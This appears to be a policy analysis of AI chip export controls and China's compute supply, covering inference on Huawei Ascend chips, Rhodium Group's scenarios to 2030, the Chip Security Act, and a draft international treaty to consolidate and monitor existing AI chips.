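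Phillips-Robins reports that Chinese developers consistently say their main constraint is that they can't buy enough AI chips. They have an interest in saying so while they are asking two governments for permission to buy more. Their behaviour in November is more convincing evidence of a shortage. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), which relies on three people familiar with the matter, describes companies trying to rent Nvidia chips outside China before Washington could restrict the practice. They would have had little reason to hurry if they had enough chips at home, though some of the rented capacity may have been for training.

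That month Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028. Tencent said its next model would be late. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) quotes an analyst at Counterpoint Research who attributes such delays to the American controls. Alibaba's slowdown matters for inference because customers run models on its cloud. But Tencent's delay suggests that training had begun to suffer too, so if the controls affected deployment first, they affected training soon after.

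### Cheap service and ample service

Chinese models remain cheap to use, and hundreds of millions of people use them, which is evidence against a severe shortage of inference capacity. If China could barely run its models, it would not have had a price war in the spring of 2026, and DeepSeek would not have promised to keep a 75 percent discount permanently.

But prices can be low even when chips are scarce, as Anthropic's price cuts showed, and low prices can worsen a shortage by increasing demand.

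Changes in DeepSeek's prices are more informative than their level. Its prices rose four- or fivefold between May and August, and its software did not become less efficient by that much. Either its costs rose, or demand outgrew the chips it could get, or it decided that it had been charging too little. The peak-hour surcharge points to demand outgrowing the supply of chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), an October analysis for SemiAnalysis, also supports this explanation, describing DeepSeek as unable to buy the compute it needs.

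The shortage also seems to affect some kinds of work more than others. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst whom Tao quotes, expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for quite some time, but thinks China could equal or surpass the United States in making practical models affordable. Global Times is not a neutral source, but the prediction about affordability is plausible for short requests to small models. It is much less plausible for agents that use trillion-parameter models and keep long records, because the number and type of chips matter more there.

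### Serving on Huawei's chips

Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips still struggle with training but have done better at inference. Early on, DeepSeek got only about 60 percent of an H100's inference performance from Huawei's Ascend 910C after adapting its software, according to Somala. At that rate, the 600,000 or so 910Cs of 2025 could do the inference work of 360,000 H100s, fewer than the 460,000 their arithmetic capacity would suggest.

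The Ascend 950 seems considerably better than older chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was serving substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on this hardware by December. Over two hours, the median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second. That is more than five times the 25 tokens a second assumed earlier for agents on older chips.

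凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that 97.2 percent of input tokens came from stored context, which the system had already processed. An average request of 98,440 tokens therefore had only about 2,800 new ones. At full load, each chip could process 26,000 new tokens a second, or about nine such requests. Without the stored context, a single request would have taken a chip nearly four seconds. Good software can make up for much of a chip's weakness in arithmetic if there is enough memory or other storage to keep the old context.

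DeepSeek calculates that each chip brings in about 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour at off-peak prices. This probably assumes a fully loaded chip, so actual revenue would be lower. But even a fifth of that would be more than the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu assumed for an hour on an H100, so serving on Ascend chips looks commercially worthwhile and not just politically useful.

These results are weaker evidence about the largest models, because Flash is DeepSeek's smaller line. Two hours of a company's own data also do not show how many chips it needed to serve all its users.

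The Ascend 950 is also a new chip, so when DeepSeek moves its users onto it, the company relies on new supply from Huawei's factories far more than on its old Nvidia stock. This is evidence that American controls leave China another source of chips, but not that China could have managed with the chips it already had. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to depend mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027.

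How far this helps depends on Huawei's output, which has been hard to predict. Somala reported that Huawei planned to make 100,000 910C chips in 2025, but You and colleagues later estimated six times that number. American companies' output was growing faster. Phillips-Robins cites public estimates that, adjusted for performance, they would produce at least 20 times as many chips as Chinese companies in 2025 and at least 50 times as many in 2026. New Chinese factories have since begun to raise output, though Xiang still sees the lack of the most advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck.

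### Rhodium's scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group has estimated how American policy and Chinese production might together change the balance between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In its first scenario, the Trump administration takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies use American chips through the large American cloud companies. The gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then narrows. In the second, Washington strictly enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap then grows from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. After that, it depends mostly on how fast China can increase its own chip production.

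| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American stock were the same size in both scenarios, Chinese companies would have about 58 percent as much compute in 2027 under strict enforcement as under the transactional policy. By 2030 they would have 29 percent as much if Chinese production grew slowly and 60 percent as much if it grew quickly. These figures are similar to the counterfactual share, except that they compare strict enforcement with a looser policy rather than with no controls.

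Chinese production matters more when American policy is strict. Under strict enforcement, rapid growth in production would give Chinese companies 3.4 times as much compute in 2030 as slow growth would, but under the transactional policy it would give them only 1.7 times as much. For anyone who thinks strict controls would greatly accelerate China's chip industry, the relevant comparison is between the 17 or the 5 in the table's bottom row and the 5 in the row above, which assumes slow growth without strict controls. If strict controls were the whole reason for rapid growth, the gap in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy.

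Both scenarios assume that Washington stops smuggling and unregulated rentals. Rhodium Group considers closing these channels essential to any coherent policy, but thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent policy between the two scenarios, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

The scenarios count total compute and don't separate inference from training. The gap between American and Chinese capacity could be wider for inference, because American companies have far more of the new 72-chip racks, which do much more agentic work than their arithmetic speed suggests. China's H20s and memory-rich Ascend chips would narrow the gap somewhat. Strict enforcement could also affect Chinese services sooner than a limit on new chips alone. Chips installed in China will keep running, but a company that rents chips in Malaysia can lose access to them when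 its contract ends.

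## Which aims of chip control the installed stock defeats

At the end of 2025 China had about a seventh as much computing capacity as the United States, but about 250,000 times as many chips as it takes to run one copy of a trillion-parameter model. Which comparison matters depends on the aim of supply controls. If the aim is relative, such as limiting how much AI work a rival can do compared with one's own country, the installed stock does little to defeat it while the world keeps adding chips quickly. If the aim involves a fixed threshold, such as preventing anyone from carrying out a particular dangerous task, the installed stock can defeat it, because an actor that already has enough chips for the task can still do it after new chips stop arriving.

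### Shares and thresholds

The counterfactual share falls after a cutoff because the actor would otherwise have kept buying chips, and better software makes no difference to it. With a fixed threshold, software matters a great deal. Suppose a task needs a certain number of H100-equivalents today, and better software divides that number by s each year. A country under a full cutoff loses a fraction δ of its chips annually, so its stock, measured against what the task requires, changes each year by a factor of

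(1 − δ) × s

If the country loses a tenth of its chips in a year and software makes each chip four times as useful for the task, as in the earlier example, the installed stock's capacity for the task grows by a factor of 3.6. The country gets closer to the threshold every year without receiving any new chips. It would fall further behind only if it lost more than 1 − 1/s of its chips annually, where s is the yearly gain from software. In this example that is 75 percent, far more than any plausible failure rate.

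Without the cutoff, the country's stock would also grow 2.5-fold a year, so the gap between the stock and the threshold would shrink by a factor of ten each year. The cutoff therefore delays when the country can do the task.

| Stock today, compared with what the task needs | Years to reach the threshold without a control | Years under a full cutoff | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough | 0 | 0 | none |
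| A tenth | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 years |
| A hundredth | 2.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 years |
| A thousandth | 3.0 | 5.4 | 2.4 years |

These delays depend heavily on how fast software improves. If software improvements only doubled each chip's usefulness every year, the delay in the last row would be about seven and a half years. The first row stays the same however fast software improves.

### A rival's total AI labour and research

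A government may want a rival to have less AI labour overall, in its companies, armed forces and laboratories. The government then needs to change the ratio between the two countries' capacity, which depends mostly on new supply. At recent growth rates, one year after a full cutoff the rival has about a third of the capacity it would otherwise have had, and after two years about an eighth.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of David Manheim who works on chip export policy argued that ten times as much compute means ten times as many agents. The critic also thought each American agent would probably be better. The same ratio applies to research, since agents that propose experiments need chips to run them.

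The strongest objection is that ten times as many agents may produce much less than ten times the value, because a country that is short of chips gives its agents the most valuable jobs first. If the value of AI labour grew with the square root of the number of agents, a country with a tenth of its rival's agents would still get about a third of the value. Nobody knows the real relationship, and it surely differs between jobs such as customer service and weapons research. Diminishing returns reduce the value of the control without enlarging the installed stock.

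Manheim's own objection was about who uses AI. He argued that if Chinese companies could automate their factories with advanced agents and American companies could not, the Chinese ones would pay for access to the models and get the growth. His critic replied that controlling chips also influences who adopts AI, because a country short of chips cannot run many models or supply its own cloud companies. Erich Grunewald, another critic, added that Chinese companies face barriers to using models such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they depend largely on Chinese models. Manheim later moved substantially towards this view.

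They also disagreed about leaks. Manheim compared chips with Russian oil, which still finds buyers despite sanctions. The first critic answered that Russia had to sell its oil for $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price in 2024 and 2025. Similarly, a control meant to limit a rival's relative capacity can work without stopping every chip. Even if a quarter of the restricted chips get through, the rival has far less capacity than it would have had without the control.

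### Dangerous uses by small groups

A government may instead want to stop a small group from using AI to plan a biological attack or break into a power grid. The outcome depends on whether the group can get enough computation for a few tasks. Other people's chips matter only where defenders use them.

Ord points out that an operator can choose how much inference each task gets, whereas a larger training run increases the compute the model needs for every task. Someone with only a few important tasks could therefore give each of them 100,000 times the usual amount of inference. In the earlier example, an ordinary reasoned answer took 5,000 tokens from a 100-billion-parameter model. Multiplying that by 100,000 gives 500 million tokens, or 10^20 operations. One H100 would need about three days for the arithmetic, or perhaps two weeks once memory slows it down. At Denain and Wu's assumed rental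 prices, two weeks would cost between $500 and $1,000.

If a chip ban works mostly like a tax, as Manheim thought, it matters to a company that wants a million chips, but a group that needs one chip for two weeks would hardly notice a doubled price. The group could also use a server bought years ago, since eight A100s can run a trillion-parameter model.

Effort on this scale won't always help, because the gains eventually level off. Developers keep finding ways to delay this, and Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Dangerous tasks also differ in how easily the group can check its results. It can easily tell whether a program breaks into a computer, which suits repeated attempts, but a laboratory procedure may take weeks to test.

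Once capable weights are available, supply controls take effect too slowly to prevent misuse, if they have any effect at all. Before then, they can help by slowing a developer's training, which delays the release of a dangerous open-weight model. This is probably the best argument for using supply controls against misuse, but its strength depends on where the weights come from. Controls on China would delay a model from DeepSeek, but not one released by or stolen from an American company.

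Defence is a partial exception because it depends on how much computing capacity defenders have relative to attackers. A software company that can run a thousand times as many agents as an attacker may find the flaws in its programs first. This is a reason to want defenders to have plenty of chips. Keeping new chips from an attacker helps only if the attacker would otherwise have worked on a large scale.

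### Who leads if AI progress accelerates soon

Some people expect AI to speed up its own development so much that whoever leads at that point may stay ahead. For them, what matters is each side's stock of chips at that point, including any it can rent. A full cutoff that begins three months before then leaves a rival with about 77 percent of the stock it would otherwise have had. Starting six months before leaves it with about 60 percent, and starting a year before leaves about 36 percent. Chips that the rival has received but not yet installed would further reduce the cutoff's early effect.

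Manheim argued in 2025 that chip policy could therefore achieve little. If AI took off quickly, the location of the chips was already settled, because policies on factories and power plants would have little effect before 2028. If progress was gradual, the benefits would spread widely before anyone gained a decisive advantage. The critic who works on export policy objected that this argument left out the years from 2025 to 2035. China probably would not catch up in chipmaking before 2035, though it might afterwards, and a compute lead of two or three years could be decisive if AI helped to build better AI. That help might be mundane, such as better chip-design tools and more efficient software.

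Grunewald estimated that new limits on chip exports in 2025 could begin to affect Chinese models in 2027, while limits on chipmaking tools would take until about 2030. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software would probably take effect between those dates. Tool limits would take longest because they affect only later factories, which need years to produce chips in quantity. He compared these dates with the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median date for AI that programs better than any human was then 2029, and Eli Lifland, who expected it in the early 2030s. On those forecasts, chip export limits would start to work before such AI arrived.

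Manheim accepted the dates but argued that a control on chipmaking tools that begins to work in 2030 does little for people who expect decisive events by 2029 or 2030. Grunewald replied that controls on tools would still matter well into the 2030s or even the 2040s. He expected China to go without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines for at least another five years. SMEE, a Chinese company founded to build lithography machines, still had essentially no market share after 23 years and had not yet produced even the best machines of the previous generation. Manheim thought Chinese subsidies could change this within a decade.

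Despite their disagreements, both thought that export limits on chips could matter within a few years and that limits on tools work slowly. By Grunewald's intervals, a limit on chips adopted at the end of 2026 would begin to affect Chinese models around the end of 2028, and a new limit on tools around 2031. Anyone who expects the decisive period sooner has to rely mostly on controls already in place or on ones that act faster. For example, the government can withdraw access to rented chips within months, as the November rule on remote access is meant to do.

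The strongest objection to relying on chips in a short race is that a rival can redirect the ones it has to frontier work, which in the earlier example was worth almost two years of growth. The leader can do the same, but if its developers already use most of its chips, it has less to gain. Manheim had another objection, which calculations about chips can't settle. He thought that if decisive events are close, it matters most that countries cooperate to prevent a loss of control over AI, and that fights over hardware make cooperation harder.

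### Halting or slowing AI by treaty

A treaty that ended the production of AI chips would stop the world's stock from growing but leave existing chips usable. At the end of 2025 the stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they could do about 500 training runs a year of the size that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. If 10% of the chips failed every year, the rest could still do about 175 such runs a year after a decade. It would take nearly 60 years before too few chips were left to finish one run in a year, or about 17 years if 30% failed annually.

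*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* covers existing chips as well as new ones. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The draft would ban training runs using more than 10^24 operations, and further training of existing models using more than 10^23. Governments would have 120 days to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in facilities declared to a new international agency, which would monitor them.

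Chip production would continue under the draft. If Anyone Builds It recommends monitoring the factories that make logic chips and high-bandwidth memory, and the later steps up to server assembly. Member countries could sell monitored chips to one another but not to outsiders, which gives outsiders a reason to join. A complete ban on production is only a fallback, in case monitoring and action against smuggling prove infeasible. A ban would leave fewer chips to divert, but it would also prevent all harmless uses of new ones.

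Monitoring production would do nothing about chips that had already left the factory. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation* explains that current chips have only limited security mechanisms, so inspectors could not reliably supervise them remotely. It argues that gathering the chips in declared places is the only feasible option at present other than destroying them. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Small clusters might have to move into bigger facilities, and their owners would use them over a network, as cloud customers already do.

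The draft presumes approval for chip sales between member countries but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. *If Anyone Builds It* justifies this difference on the grounds that the lifecycle of AI chips is "typically only a few years", while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. A country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

The contrast with factories is sound, but owners keep chips for only "a few years" when better ones are arriving. They would keep them longer under a complete ban on production, so a government that chose the fallback would have an even greater need to control existing chips.

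Unlike ending production, gathering chips also has an immediate effect. *If Anyone Builds It* expects that authorities could locate large data centres within days or weeks, though moving smaller clusters might take longer because the new sites would need space. A related draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would begin with the largest clusters because they are the easiest to detect. It would require the sites receiving the chips to install tamper-proof cameras and devices that limit their connection bandwidth. These limits would make it hard to combine several sites for training but would hardly affect inference, whose traffic is mostly text.

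The treaty draft's limits on training and cluster size suit its aim of preventing more capable systems. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need two years to do 10^24 operations, and at a more ordinary speed they would need about 2,500 years for a run like Grok 4's. The cluster limit is much looser for inference. By the earlier memory calculation, sixteen H100s can run two copies of Kimi K2.6 and about 60 long agent tasks at once. The limit also covers arithmetic speed but not memory, so 107 of Nvidia's H20s would fall just below it. Together they have eight times as much memory as sixteen H100s, enough for nearly 800 such tasks. If they also had to read each agent's new input, their slow arithmetic would limit them to about 170, still nearly three times as many as the H100s could run.

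The draft deliberately allows a good deal of inference, since monitored data centres could keep running old models. Better software could make these installed chips more useful every year, and *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It can be read as a response to that. It would restrict research that makes developing, deploying or using AI more efficient, as well as research on training across scattered hardware. If the restriction worked, s in the formula above would stay close to 1, and an actor with too few chips for a dangerous task would not catch up simply by waiting.

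The strongest objection is that the treaty leaves every member close to being able to break it. A country that withdrew and seized a single site of 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run like Grok 4's in about five months. Gathering the chips makes such a breach easier to notice and the chips easier to destroy, but doesn't remove the danger. A model developed outside the treaty, or stolen, could also run immediately on chips that members were using legally. Inspectors would also have to distinguish permitted inference from rollouts for a forbidden reinforcement learning run, and the two look much alike on the chips that generate them.

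### What could reach the chips already installed

The measures governments could use on installed chips differ in how much they reveal about inference and how much of today's stock they could cover.

| Measure | What it could reveal about inference | How much of the present stock it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Registering owners | How many chips each owner has, but not how they use them | Most legally sold chips, but few smuggled ones |
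| Checking locations | Whether a chip is in the country where it should be | Few chips so far, and more as new ones arrive |
| Gathering chips in monitored sites | Potentially what kind of work the chips do and which models they run | Large sites quickly, small ones with difficulty |
| Duties on cloud providers | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Only rented chips |

Registration is the simplest aim. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that governments could require owners to report clusters above the limit, check sellers' records and interview people who build data centres. It says intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Whether they could find sites of 1,000 is uncertain, and sites below 100 may be quite hard to find. A register would show a government how much inference an owner could do, which is useful for estimating a rival's total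 capacity. It would help little against a small group with one server, which might never be registered.

Location checks have made the most practical progress. In 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove which chips they have and where. According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026), the company announced on 30 November that cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use the tool. The records feed audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement to begin. It also cites an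 estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from most of China, but not one building from another. Location checks don't show whether a chip is training a model, serving customers or standing idle.

Only monitored sites would give a government direct evidence of what chips do. In principle, inspectors there could check which models an operator loads and whether the chips exchange data as they would in pre-training. Future chips might allow similar checks from a distance. *If Anyone Builds It* relies on estimates by Aarne and colleagues (2024) that developing mechanisms secure enough for use between countries that distrust each other would take two to five years. It suggests that fitting them to old chips could take only one or two years if governments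 were already tracking the hardware.

A cloud provider usually knows its customer's name, the number of chips rented and the length of the contract, and it may be able to distinguish training from inference by the traffic between servers. A company that serves its own model also sees the requests. Providers are therefore well placed to detect some kinds of misuse, but only by people who rent chips or buy access to a model. Ord expects customer-identification rules, data-centre monitoring and export controls to become less effective as inference spreads to more suppliers. That concern is strongest for small users, since a company that wants 100,000 chips still has few places to rent them.

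Chipmaking tools are easier to control after installation than chips are, because they need regular maintenance from their makers. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted tools in China. Installed AI chips depend much less on Nvidia's technicians, and a data centre can keep running them with its own staff.

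### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks or similar measures for advanced chips that leave the United States. As of 4 December 2026, it was close to passage but not yet law.

Sponsors introduced the chip-tracking bill in May 2025. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By July lawmakers were trying to attach the tracking bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October the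 full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need for more rules, saying on 21 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, nevertheless backed the package of three bills, made up of the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and expected the text of the defence bill within days.

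The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose signals from the chip, statements by companies or periodic inspections. Rehman objects that the bill does not require surprise inspections, so owners could move smuggled chips before inspectors arrive.

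On that wording, a chip already installed abroad would be exempt from the requirement until somebody moved it or it changed hands. Chips inside the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, would also be exempt while they stayed there. The act could still cover most of the foreign stock before long, because new chips would outnumber old ones. If the requirement began at the end of 2027 and the stock abroad grew at recent rates, chips without the mechanism would make up 36 percent of that stock after one year and 13 percent after two.

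If a treaty stopped production, no new chips with better security would arrive to replace the old ones. Inspectors would then have to fit security mechanisms to existing chips or keep those chips in monitored sites.

### Rules that apply to inference itself

Many AI rules depend on how much computation was used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's AI safety law uses a threshold of 10^26. Ord warns that a model below such a threshold may perform like one above it if the operator gives it enough inference. He suggests that regulators could keep the high threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models that developers have trained further to reason at length. This would catch more of the relevant models but make the rule more complicated and its boundary less clear.

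Another option is to regulate models by what they can do with a large inference budget. Ord notes that the European Union's code of practice already requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risk, and that the EU's AI Act allows officials to designate models by their capabilities. The test has to use a budget that a determined user could afford. In the example above, $1,000 bought 100,000 times the ordinary effort, so a test that stops after a few thousand tokens could miss a serious danger.

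The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It would still let non-member countries use chips in member countries over a network, subject to monitoring, but members could ban such rentals if necessary. Members could also stop those countries from using AI models that members serve. A ban on model access would directly restrict inference and could take effect almost immediately, whatever the age of the chips. It would not affect anyone who had already downloaded a capable model and had a server to run it on.
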